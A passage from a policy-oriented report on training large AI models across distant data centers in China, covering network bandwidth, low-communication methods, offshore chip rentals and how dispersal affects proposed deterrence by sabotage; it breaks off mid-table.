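The researchers allowed a slowdown of 5 percent. Links of 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second would complete each merge in about 220 milliseconds, including 24 milliseconds of fiber delay. That meets the limit even if merging doesn't overlap with computation. The scenario assumes a batch size extrapolated well beyond any that developers have published. If a batch that large slowed learning, the developer would need shorter steps and even faster links. An earlier Epoch AI study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, identified links of 4 to 20 petabits per second as a possible limit on such runs.

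### Why two simulations disagree about distance

Chen and colleagues at ETH Zürich designed CrossPipe, like GeoPipe, to keep late deliveries from stalling a pipeline that spans data centers. CrossPipe treats each transfer as a task with its own duration and schedules transfers and calculations together. It also splits the backward work into two parts. It first runs the part that the neighboring group of chips needs to continue. The other part produces the chips' own weight updates, which aren't needed until later, so the scheduler uses it to fill gaps.

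The researchers tested the schedules on 32 chips of a Swiss supercomputer, adding artificial delays and limits on bandwidth. Training took up to 33.6 percent less time than with ordinary schedules using the same memory. In one trial, the delay was twice as long as the forward work on a piece, or about 76 milliseconds, which corresponds to some 15,000 kilometers of fiber. With twice the memory and twice the batch, the best schedule took 0.115 seconds per piece, about 6 percent longer than the 0.108 seconds it took with the same memory and batch but no delay.

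Low bandwidth did more harm. When sending a piece took twice as long as its forward computation, and the delay was short, the best schedule took 0.144 seconds, a third longer than with no restriction. With long delay and low bandwidth, going from two sites to four added another 23 percent. The chips were all identical. The researchers suggest giving faster chips more layers when the chips are mixed, but they did not test this.

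They also simulated training Llama 3 405B on 8,192 chips at two sites. Delays between 4 and 128 milliseconds made little difference, because each stage of the pipeline needed about 109 milliseconds for the forward work on one piece. Bandwidth mattered much more. On a line of 4 gigabytes (32 gigabits) per second, the pipeline ran up to 3.05 times as fast as data parallelism, partly because the simulation assumed that data-parallel traffic never overlaps with calculation. At 64 gigabytes per second, the pipeline was still 1.3 times slower than a single site. The traffic formula above gives an average of about 55 gigabytes per second for this job, so a line with capacity only slightly above the average traffic is too small.

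A simulation from May 2026 seems to contradict all this. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) simulated data-parallel training of GPT-3 at two sites between 0.3 and 1,000 kilometers apart. At 1,000 kilometers of ordinary fiber, training on 8,192 H100s took about 26 times as long as at 0.3 kilometers. On A100s, an older and slower chip, it took about four times as long. In a smaller configuration, doubling the bandwidth improved the overlap between calculation and communication by at most 0.66 percent. The researchers conclude that the best distance between two clusters is 10 to 100 kilometers.

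In every configuration the researchers simulated, efficiency fell as distance grew, so the best spacing for training is the shortest. The "optimum" of 10 to 100 kilometers is the range where hollow fiber has its largest advantage over ordinary fiber while the total loss is still tolerable. The researchers work for Corning, which makes optical fiber, and their recommendation is about where a better fiber is worth buying.

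The 26-fold slowdown comes mainly from a large n. The simulated chips exchange updates layer by layer, and GPT-3's largest version has 96 layers. If the exchanges happen one after another and each needs a 10-millisecond round trip, they take about a second per step, and more bandwidth can't shorten that. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by bundling many layers into one message or by sending messages without waiting for each reply, but Papavasileiou and colleagues left bundling and pipelines for later work.

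The effect of a delay also depends on the length of the training step. A one-second delay adds less than 2 percent to a Purple Mountain step of 60 seconds. The steps in the Corning simulation must have been far shorter for delays of this kind to make them 26 times as long. Faster chips shorten the step further, which is why the delays slowed the H100s more than the A100s.

The 2,000-kilometer tests and the Corning simulation can both be right. A job with long steps and few waits on the network can be split between sites across China, but one with short steps and a hundred waits should stay within a metropolitan area. Developers can choose which kind to run, though their options narrow as the cluster becomes faster.

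### Merging once every hundred steps

Low-communication training attacks the traffic itself. Its best-known form is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. M sites start from the same parameters, θ_old. Each trains alone on its own data for H steps and arrives at slightly different parameters, θ_m. The sites then average how far they have moved:

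Δ = [(θ_old − θ_1) + (θ_old − θ_2) + … + (θ_old − θ_M)] / M

The system treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update θ_old. This outer update has momentum, so it carries over part of the direction of earlier merges. All the sites then continue from the new version. In the DiLoCo experiments, this method produced a much better model than simply averaging the sites' parameters.

If a model has a trillion parameters, each step takes 30 seconds and the sites merge their copies every 100 steps, each site sends 2 terabytes every 50 minutes, an average of about 5 gigabits per second. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and merges them at different times, so traffic stays near its average. With 100 fragments, each site would send 20 gigabytes per step while its chips kept calculating. A single 10-gigabit line could carry this traffic. Even without fragments, a 400-gigabit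 line would leave the chips idle for 40 seconds in every 50 minutes, a loss of about 1.3 percent.

Each site needs room for a complete copy of the model. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 16 terabytes for this one-trillion-parameter model. In principle, 250 chips with 64 gigabytes each could hold that, although intermediate results would require more memory. A site with 10,000 chips would have enough.

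In earlier versions of DiLoCo, every site had to wait for the slowest one at each merge. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) removes this requirement. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, as long as a minimum number have reported, and waits a little longer for stragglers if there is time to spare. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that drops out picks up the current parameters when it returns.

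The Google team simulated how this would work on large systems in which each chip fails once a year. With 150,000 chips in a single group that can shrink to keep running after a failure, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work. With four independent groups, the share rose to 96 percent. On these assumptions, splitting a large run into loosely connected parts might save more time on breakdowns than it loses on the network. It would also let the other sites keep training if one lost power or its network connection, as long as the central program kept running.

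It is still unclear whether a model trained this way learns as well as one trained with ordinary data parallelism. Decoupled DiLoCo reports comparable results on text and image tasks, for both dense and sparse models. But the experiments ran on only about a thousand chips, and simulated the failures expected at the scale of a million by shrinking the batch. Google has more experience with the method than anyone else, but it also invented the method, so its results are not independent evidence.

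Results from outside Google are more mixed. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that low-communication methods often cut how frequently merging happens by a factor of up to 500. Start-ups had used these methods to train models of about 10 billion parameters over the internet, with chips on different continents. For one of these models, INTELLECT-1, merging happened every 38 minutes. The models did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size. This is weak evidence against the method, because the start-ups mainly wanted to show that such training was possible and may also have had poorer data or less experience.

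Researchers are still adjusting the technique. Two papers from November, *DistP* (2026) and *LACCO* (2026), cover carrying training settings over from small models to large ones and overlapping local training with communication, respectively. A developer who committed a frontier run to low-communication training now would save nearly all the bandwidth but risk months of computing on a method that has no public success at that scale. Taking that risk would be sensible only if the developer couldn't use ordinary methods.

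### Bandwidth, money or chips

The table compares these needs with the 800-gigabit channels in China's plans. The pipeline rows give average traffic, so a real line would need some spare capacity.

| Run | Method | Rate each way | Channels of 800 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 H20s, Purple Mountain model | Pipeline | 0.5 Gb/s | Less than 1 |
| 100,000 H20s, same model | Pipeline | 2 Tb/s | 3 |
| 100,000 H100s, same model | Pipeline | 14 Tb/s | 18 |
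| 100,000 H100s, Llama 3 405B | Pipeline | 4 Tb/s | 6 |
| 100,000 H100s, DeepSeek-V3 | Pipeline | 21 Tb/s | 26 |
| 100,000 H20s, trillion-parameter model | Merge every step, 5% loss | 10 Tb/s | 13 |
| 100,000 H100s, trillion-parameter model | Merge every step, 5% loss | 68 Tb/s | 85 |
| 100,000 H20s, trillion-parameter model | Merge every 100 steps | 5 Gb/s | Less than 1 |
| Epoch AI's run, 72 trillion parameters | Merge every step | 6,000 Tb/s | 7,500 |

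A single 400- or 800-gigabit channel would be too slow for most of the runs with 100,000 chips. Each channel is one color of light, though, and a fiber carries many at once. Epoch AI assumes 64 channels of 800 gigabits on each pair of fibers, or about 51 terabits per second in each direction. One pair would be enough for every run in the table except the two most demanding, and the trillion-parameter run on H100s would fit on two. Faster signals degrade over shorter distances, so the longest Chinese routes may have to use 400-gigabit channels, 64 of which would carry about 26 terabits per second in each direction.

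The roadmaps specify the speed of each channel but not how many channels one customer could have. A frontier developer would have to reserve between three and a few dozen channels for months, on lines where demand already strains capacity. China Telecom's 500-kilometer trial had a capacity of 3.2 terabits per second, so a 10-terabit line would need about three times as much. That would be a large order for an operator, but well within known technology.

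Developers don't need to buy as much bandwidth as possible, either. In their three-site experiment, Dai and colleagues found the amount of bandwidth that best balanced cost against efficiency for each model size and distance. Starting more pieces early also gave each transfer more time, which reduced the bandwidth the job needed.

The network would be cheap compared with the chips. Epoch AI estimates that its whole 6-petabit network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. The estimate covers laying the fiber and buying switches, but amplifiers and long-distance optical equipment would add to it. Other evidence suggests that real networks cost more. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Dylan Patel of the research company SemiAnalysis says that Microsoft alone has signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion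 to connect its data centers, though those deals presumably serve many purposes besides training.

Laying a new 2,000-kilometer cable would cost $106 million at Epoch AI's American price of about $53,000 per kilometer. At Epoch's price for Nvidia's server racks, 100,000 chips would cost about $4.2 billion. Even if optical equipment tripled the cost of the route, the total would still be less than a tenth of the cost of the chips. China also already has cables between its hubs, so an operator could often add equipment to existing fiber instead of laying new cable.

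China would therefore run out of chips for Epoch AI's hypothetical cluster before its lack of petabit links became a constraint. The cluster would perform 2 × 10^22 operations per second, nearly eight times the industry ministry's total for all of China's intelligent computing in September 2026. If Epoch AI counted 8-bit operations and the ministry counted 16-bit ones, the ratio would still be almost four.

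At the more realistic scale of 100,000 chips, the difficulty is finding enough suitable chips at a few sites. If each facility had 10,000, a developer would need ten sites, several times as many as any detailed Chinese test has used. CrossPipe's losses at four sites suggest that a pipeline through ten would perform poorly on weak lines. A ring of data-parallel sites would handle ten sites better, but it would run only as fast as its slowest site. Low-communication training is the only one of the three methods that tolerates both many sites and uneven chips, but its results at frontier scale are the least certain. With two or three large sites, a developer could use the ordinary methods and a few dozen reserved channels.

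## Where frontier developers train their models

Published accounts of China's leading models mostly describe training on one large cluster, which in recent years has often been outside China. Developers who could not get enough good chips at home have rented American chips in foreign data centers instead of linking several Chinese hubs.

### Rented chips abroad

By late 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training the latest versions of their Qwen and Doubao models in Southeast Asia, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times. Chinese companies typically lease capacity there from non-Chinese owners, many of whom have high-end Nvidia chips. Offshore training grew steadily after Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. But Chinese companies can't take private data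 out of the country, so they still have to customize models for many domestic clients in China.

ByteDance was assembling more than $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia's newer Blackwell systems outside China through Aolani Cloud, a Singaporean provider, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Trivium China's *ByteDance taps cloud loophole to access Nvidia chips* (2026). The systems were to support ByteDance's AI research and its customers abroad.

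A smaller developer moved an entire training job to Malaysia. Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips* describes four engineers who flew there from Beijing with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. The developer had rented about 300 servers at one Malaysian data center and planned to bring the finished model home. A two-month transfer would average about 120 megabits per second. A reserved 400-gigabit-per-second line between Chinese hubs could carry the same data in under half an hour.

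In November 2026 the United States began requiring companies abroad to get a license before leasing significant amounts of restricted Nvidia computing power to Chinese customers. Existing leases have 90 days to comply, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The rule exempts some commercial uses, such as social media, and its effect depends largely on enforcement. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had estimated that remote access would supply about 24 percent of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026. About three-quarters of this remote capacity is in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. China's official totals count facilities in China, so they presumably exclude it.

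If the rule holds, developers will have to do more of their training at home. That gives them a new reason to pool domestic chips, though they could also build larger domestic sites.

### DeepSeek and the move to Inner Mongolia

DeepSeek already trains in China. People familiar with the company told the Financial Times that it had built up a sizeable Nvidia cluster before the export bans. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, according to *DeepSeek to expand computing power with new data center in China*. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, made for the Chinese market. Each H800 provides roughly one PFLOPS, so the 2,048 chips together had less than 2 percent of the capacity that Qingyang reported at the end of 2025.

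It is less clear which chips DeepSeek has used since then. In December 2025 the technology publication The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing a model on smuggled Blackwells. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), companies had installed the chips in data centers abroad, then dismantled them and shipped them to China after they passed inspection. Two months later a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, probably clustered at its data center in Inner Mongolia, but wouldn't explain how the government knew this, according to *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). Forkast, a news site, reports that DeepSeek denied the allegation and that Nvidia had seen no evidence of smuggled hardware.

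Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed more broadly on X in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Blackwells, as Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. This claim is unverified, and it is unclear whether the chips were in China or rented abroad. The claims about DeepSeek are plausible but unproven. Even if the American official was right, the chips were together at one site in one hub.

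DeepSeek's plans also center on Inner Mongolia. In April 2026 the company advertised data center jobs in the city of Ulanqab, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026). It wants a one-gigawatt campus there, with some capacity opening in late 2027 or early 2028, and will lease more from other companies. ServerNews' *DeepSeek to Build Its Own Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia*, citing Bloomberg, adds that more than a dozen companies may have projects in the same city.

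DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, mainly to run its models. It doesn't currently intend to train on them. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* reports that Huawei may make only a few hundred thousand of these chips in 2026, so the order could take more than a year to fill.

ByteDance may already have a large base in Ulanqab. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes an operating campus with computing power equal to about 123,000 H100s, probably from Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. VNET, the data center company that runs the campus, has said that it handles training-related requests. Epoch AI labels ByteDance's ownership and use of the chips as speculative. It also estimated the capacity indirectly, from satellite images, cooling equipment and assumptions about the chips.

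Epoch AI's estimate for the campus comes to about 120,000 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision, slightly more than all of Qingyang reported at the end of 2025. At 40 percent of theoretical speed, the campus could complete the largest training run known in 2025 in about four months. The campus is a stronger case for single-site training than Qingyang because one company runs it and most of its chips are probably alike.

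### Large runs with published details

A 2025 study of AI infrastructure by CAICT researchers describes several large training runs. The table also includes DeepSeek-V3 and a model that the delivery company Meituan announced in June 2026.

| Developer and model | Chips | Where |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 Nvidia H800s | One cluster, place not named |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | A cluster of about 10,000 GPUs | Alibaba Cloud, place not named |
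| China Mobile, Jiutian (200 billion) | A cluster of about 10,000 Chinese chips | Place not named |
| China Telecom, Xingchen (a trillion) | A pool of about 10,000 Chinese chips | Lingang, Shanghai |
| Meituan, model not named | 50,000 Chinese chips | Place and number of sites not named |

China Telecom and China Mobile had as much reason as any Chinese developer to train their flagship models over the national network. They own data centers across the country and much of the fiber between them, and both have tested cross-site training. Yet each trained its flagship model on a single cluster or local pool of about 10,000 chips.

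These runs are small by international standards, so we can't tell from them what the operators would do if they needed 100,000 chips. But they suggest that Chinese developers use cross-site training as a fallback when a single site runs out of room.

### What a large developer asks for

The Purple Mountain engineers describe the same preference in their white paper and expect large developers to use at most three centers. The developers' first choice is a single machine room. If that is impossible, they would rather have the servers moved close together than use available capacity in distant provinces.

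The engineers call this approach "stretching" dedicated computing power. The developer connects two or three chosen centers by private fiber or reserved optical circuits, puts every server under one management system, and tries to run its usual training software unchanged. The connected centers are meant to behave like a single cluster despite the distance between them. This approach requires almost none of the national network's systems for finding spare chips, translating between different owners' systems, or dividing up the bill.

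The pooled network is meant for smaller jobs, in which companies adapt an existing model. According to the engineers, many developers stopped building their own general models after DeepSeek released its models openly in early 2025, which left computing centers with spare capacity. The engineers want the network to fill that capacity with these smaller jobs.

This is good evidence that China did not design the network for frontier training. It comes from people who have done more than almost anyone in China to make cross-site training work, and who would gain a lot of prestige by claiming that their system was for the country's largest models.

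The engineers don't speak for the government, though. The 2025 interconnection plan calls for mixed training on as many as 100,000 chips, which shows that the industry ministry has larger jobs in mind as well. The engineers also say that work on linking sites for general models is valuable because advanced AI is strategically important, but they don't expect the shared scheduler to do it.

### Scarce chips and bigger machines

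The white paper describes China's supply of high-end AI computing as "few, mixed, scattered". Export controls keep the best Nvidia chips scarce, and competing sellers divide up the few that arrive. The rest of the supply is domestic chips of several incompatible makes, and local governments have spread the chips among many cities.

CAICT's figures suggest that China is short of only some kinds of AI chips. Buyers in China acquired more than 2.7 million accelerators in 2024, including over 820,000 from Chinese makers, whose share had doubled in a year to 30 percent. Developers still have trouble finding tens of thousands of good, matching chips that one owner can connect.

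The local centers are a poor substitute for a large campus. Wuhan's AI computing center, one of the better known, has 400 PFLOPS, and it would take 300 centers of that size to match the estimated capacity of the Ulanqab campus. No known method of cross-site training would make that many centers a practical alternative.

Mixing chips is difficult even at one site. The Purple Mountain system measures each kind of chip by its speed, memory and connections, then assigns it enough of the model's layers that all stages of the pipeline finish at about the same time. Each kind also needs its own versions of the basic calculations and of the software that moves data. Gao Linli, a senior vice-president at the Chinese chip company Moore Threads, wants one set of code to run on all domestic hardware. She says in China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) that adapting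 to each supplier's toolkit is too expensive for developers.

Chipmakers have responded to weaker chips mainly by connecting more of them closely. A supernode joins many chips, often hundreds, with links so fast that software can use them almost like one large server. Huawei's Ascend 384 supernode connects 384 chips and has 15 times as much bandwidth between servers as an ordinary design, according to CAICT. Huawei's newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD was on show in Shanghai in July 2026, along with the Dawning 8000, a system of 100,000 domestic AI chips from the server maker Sugon. The Dawning 8000 is probably the machine now operating in Zhengzhou. A Lenovo executive told China Daily that the company's supernodes are over 30 percent more efficient than traditional servers, which is best read as an upper estimate because Lenovo sells them.

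The chip shortage encourages dispersed training only where the chips are already installed and nobody can move them. Buyers of new chips decide where to put them. A buyer who has paid for a supernode's very fast links has every reason to keep it in one hall, because the speed advantage is lost once data has to leave the site. The shortage also favors concentration, because DeepSeek's order alone could take up a large part of a year's output of Huawei's 950DT. Suppliers that can fill only a few orders of that size will equip a few large sites.

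Supernodes could eventually make cross-site training easier. Sugon's vice-president, Li Liu, expects them to become standard units instead of custom machines. Two hubs with identical supernodes from one supplier would avoid most of the problems of mixing chips, and a developer could link them by the ordinary methods. On balance, chip supply pushes Chinese developers toward single sites for now, but it could leave them with several large, similar sites that are easier to connect than the ones they have today.

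### Training across data centers outside China

Google trained Gemini 1.5, released in 2024, across several data centers, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5 in 2025. Kryś and colleagues found no public figures for the distances between the sites, which could have been neighboring campuses or hundreds of kilometers apart. They contrast these runs with Grok 3, which xAI trained at one location.

Both examples are now old, and a model with the same computing budget could be trained at one of today's larger campuses. They still show that a frontier developer can train a commercially successful kind of model at more than one site. In both cases, one company coordinated the whole run. This arrangement resembles the "stretched" cluster that the Purple Mountain engineers describe, and it is little evidence that a scheme combining chips from many makers and owners would work.

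American developers also have a different motive for splitting training between sites. Kryś and colleagues attribute the practice mainly to electricity needs, since the largest runs already drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025 and could need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. A company that can't get that much power in one place has to divide the job. Power is plentiful in China's western hubs, so Chinese developers are more likely to run short of good chips than of electricity, and dividing a job doesn't give them more chips.

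### Reinforcement learning over long distances

Cross-site training is much easier in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict large amounts of text, and the chips must constantly combine their results. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, copies of the model try to solve math problems or write programs, and a checker scores their attempts. The developer then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

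Engineers can use one group of chips to generate the attempts, called rollouts, and another group, the trainers, to calculate the update. A rollout is ordinary inference, so each copy of the model can work alone. The questions and answers are small, so the only heavy traffic between the groups is a fresh set of parameters after each update, usually every few minutes to tens of minutes. Rollouts can take more than 90 percent of the total training time, so adding chips for them helps even if those chips are far away.

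*TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ByteDance built to track which chips already hold the newest parameters and direct other chips to copy from them. When rollout chips are in a second data center, one group fetches the parameters over the slow link between the sites, and the others copy from that group over the fast local network.

The researchers tested this with a nine-billion-parameter model. Sixteen Nvidia chips in one data center trained the model, and eight in another generated rollouts in four groups of two. Each server had a 200-gigabit-per-second connection to the other site. With the older system, each group fetched the parameters separately, so the groups competed for the link and every rollout chip waited 7.8 seconds. With TensorHub, chips in the first group waited 2.5 seconds and those in the other three groups waited 0.45 seconds. A full training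 step went from 68 seconds to 60.

In total, the rollout chips lost about 62 chip-seconds per update with the old system and 8 with TensorHub. Another version receives the parameters in the server's ordinary memory while the chips keep working, which cuts the first group's wait to 0.21 seconds. The researchers report that lost time fell by a factor of up to 19, which fits this version.

The test was small, but the traffic would remain modest for a much larger model. The mock trillion-parameter model in the researchers' other tests took up about 1.06 terabytes, so one copy would cross an 800-gigabit channel in about 11 seconds. With a new copy sent every ten minutes, traffic would average 14 gigabits per second, several hundred times less than the 10 terabits per second that a pre-training run on 100,000 H20s might need. Distance would add only milliseconds if the line didn't lose many packets.

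Ye and colleagues say that ByteDance regularly uses TensorHub for its most advanced reinforcement learning, and that the two-site test reflects situations the company meets in practice. This is the closest the public record comes to showing a leading Chinese developer using distant sites for one model. But the researchers don't identify the data centers, so their account isn't evidence that the work runs between Chinese hubs.

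The method might suit DeepSeek's plans particularly well, because a developer could update its model on a limited stock of Nvidia chips and generate rollouts on the many Huawei chips it had bought for inference. DeepSeek hasn't announced such an arrangement, and TensorHub's test used Nvidia chips for both tasks. Chips from different makers can produce slightly different outputs from the same parameters, and the developer would have to correct for this.

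Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the need for a large pre-training site. CAICT put pre-training at 90 to 99 percent of the computing used to train a large model, although that probably understates reinforcement learning's share in the newest reasoning models. Results from widely scattered training are also mixed. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-2, which a start-up trained this way, seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the scattering of the chips may not have been the cause.

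If a rollout site dropped out, training could continue with fewer attempts to learn from, but losing the training site would stop updates. The rollout sites would still have complete copies of the model's recent parameters, which would preserve most of what it had learned. They wouldn't normally have the extra data that the training software keeps from one step to the next, so to resume smoothly the developer would need a full saved copy that included this data at another site, along with enough suitable chips to take over the training.

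## How dispersal changes a rival's calculation in deterrence theory

Some strategists want states to deter one another from building the most powerful AI by threatening to wreck each other's projects. A developer's ability to resume a training run at a second site therefore matters to rival governments.

The best-known proposal of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly every kind of mental work, might invent weapons its rivals could not counter and might even undermine their nuclear forces. They expect that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's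 project, and carry out the threat if necessary, rather than let this happen. In their view, a government that knew this would hesitate to seek dominance.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja explain that a state under MAD punishes an attack that has already happened, while a state under MAIM disables a project before it can succeed. The state can do so anonymously, because the risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can prove who was responsible.

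For deterrence to work, a rival must be able to find the project, recognize it as dangerous, and set it back far enough to matter. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can already do this. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and the data centers that house it are so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Most labs have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating sabotage, from cyberattacks to, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centers. In its account, stability depends on each side having enough visibility and enough capacity for sabotage. Dispersed training could make a project harder to detect and harder to sabotage.

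### Would the threat deter anyone?

Critics doubted the deterrence scheme even for a project at a single site. Perhaps the most awkward objection, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, came from Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They argued that the outcome is essentially the same whether a state halts its AI program under threat or defies the threat and loses the program to an attack, so it might as well carry on and hope. Dispersal strengthens this objection, because a state that expects an attack to destroy only part of its program loses less by defying the threat than by obeying it.

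Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't have to stop a determined state to be useful. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. It would also confirm its rivals' worst suspicions by refusing to negotiate or let others see what it was doing.

This answer is reasonable if the state is moving its chips into a mountain, but it fits China's data centers poorly. China is spreading them out for cheap electricity and regional growth, and the fiber between two hubs costs little compared with the chips. Its computing base could become harder to disable without China spending much extra on protection or revealing anything about its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja don't discuss splitting one training run between sites.

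*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, is about the risk of misreading such a program. In one of his examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that it is pulling ahead, and activates plans for sabotage, when China was actually preparing "a nationwide cloud computing initiative". Arnold seems to have meant this as a hypothetical, but the initiative closely resembles the national integrated computing network. He worries equally about the opposite mistake, in which spies count chips correctly but miss a more important new model design.

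Other critics focus on when a rival should act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford compares MAIM unfavorably with nuclear deterrence because a nuclear strike is a distinct event, whereas AI projects become dangerous gradually. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that MAIM also assumes there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect in time to intervene.

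Hendrycks and Khoja propose such a level, the point at which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human help. They expect superintelligence to follow months or years later. They add that deterrence has often worked without precise limits, and that a state can use early, mild sabotage to show a rival it has gone too far. Dispersal adds a difficulty because a government can add sites and connect them one by one, as China is doing, and no single addition is an obvious moment to object.

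Oscar Delaney tries to quantify the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He assumes that the United States leads and China sabotages, but notes that the logic also works with the roles reversed. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and if it does, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent.

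He doubts the last step partly because a country with distributed training might keep going after an attack. But he also argues that computing is currently very centralized and that protecting it would take time and money. If dispersal lowered his estimate for that step from 60 to 40 percent, the product of his estimates would fall to about 17 percent. It would probably fall further, because a country that expects its attacks to fail is less likely to launch them. The estimates are one researcher's judgments, and they are more useful for seeing how dispersal affects the argument than for prediction.

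### Eight invented sites

Dispersal might reduce the damage a rival can do. Suppose a country has eight equal sites, all working on one training run with 100 days left, and a rival disables three. The other five have 62.5 percent of the original capacity, so the remaining work takes 160 days if the run can continue on them as efficiently as before.

A second country also has eight sites, but they hold 30, 20, 15, 10, 10, 5, 5 and 5 percent of its capacity. If it loses the largest three, it has 35 percent left and needs 286 days. Its capacity is as concentrated as if it had about 5.6 equal sites, by a common measure that divides one by the sum of the squared shares. China looks more like the second country than the first, because a few very large zones hold much of its capacity.

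The delay is 60 days in the first country and 186 in the second. By Delaney's standard of six months, only the second attack would succeed, and barely. But a shorter delay might be enough for a rival that is close behind. Wildeford and Delaney have argued elsewhere that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. If so, a two-month delay could decide which country finishes first.

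Both examples assume that the run was already using every chip in the country. In practice, a government could take chips from other work. Suppose the run needs only 20 percent of the second country's capacity. Before the attack, it fits at either of the two largest sites. After the attack, the country still has 35 percent of its original capacity, enough for the run at full speed, but no remaining site has more than 10 percent. The developer has to train across at least two sites or accept a much slower run.

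Cross-site training could therefore be more useful as a backup than as routine practice. A country whose largest sites can each host a frontier training run gains little from cross-site training in peacetime, but would need it if it lost those sites. Engineers would have to build and rehearse the system in advance, and the remaining sites would need suitable chips and network links between them.

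### Hiding a run among many sites

Dispersal can also make it harder for a rival to know where a run is. Suppose that a country has 30 similar sites and a run uses three of them. If a rival can't tell which, three random choices include at least one of the right sites 28 percent of the time:

1 − (27/30 × 26/29 × 25/28) ≈ 0.28.

If the whole run were at one of the 30 sites, a rival choosing three sites at random would hit it 10 percent of the time. Splitting a hidden run across three sites therefore nearly triples the chance that the rival will hit some part of it, but makes the developer far less likely to lose everything at once. The chance that the rival's three choices include all three sites is one in 4,060, compared with one in ten for a run at one site.

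The concealment comes from having many similar sites and a poorly informed rival, so a developer can benefit from it without training across sites. It also disappears quickly as the rival learns more. If intelligence narrows the 30 candidates to six, a rival choosing three of them at random will pick at least one of the right sites 95 percent of the time.

A real frontier training run could be hidden in far fewer places. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication training doesn't reduce the number of chips a leading developer needs, and only a small minority of data centers have tens of thousands of them. A rival that can tell which campuses are large can therefore rule out most of the country's data centers.

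Traffic between sites can also reveal a training run. Merging full updates at every step might take terabits per second for months, and at least the network operator would know about it. Low-communication training might need only a few gigabits per second, which looks much more like ordinary traffic. Kryś and colleagues discuss this problem for regulators, because developers may divide a run among several cloud companies to stay under legal limits. They think regulators might detect such runs from data volumes and network addresses, but only if the cloud companies share information. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less access than a regulator.

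*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) presents the most pessimistic view, that outsiders could lose the ability to detect frontier runs physically within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. Whether it will is uncertain, since low-communication training is still unproven at frontier scale. For the next few years, a rival is more likely to know roughly where the large machines are than what they are being used for.

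The false alarm in Arnold's example therefore remains a serious danger. A campus can train a frontier model one month and run a chatbot the next. A national scheduler that moves jobs between campuses would make a rival's information go out of date faster, even if it never split a job between them.

### Why the training method matters

The capacity examples assumed that losing a site only slows a training run, but the effect depends on how engineers have divided the model.

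If training uses data parallelism, it can continue after the loss of a site because every site has the whole model. Losing one of three equal sites would extend 100 days of remaining work to 150. In a pipeline, each site holds only some of the model's layers, so losing one stops training until engineers replace the missing layers.

If three sites each work 90 percent of the time and fail independently, all three work at once about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

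| Arrangement | What the run needs | Time when it can run | Average speed, as a share of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run at one large site | That site | 90% | 90% |
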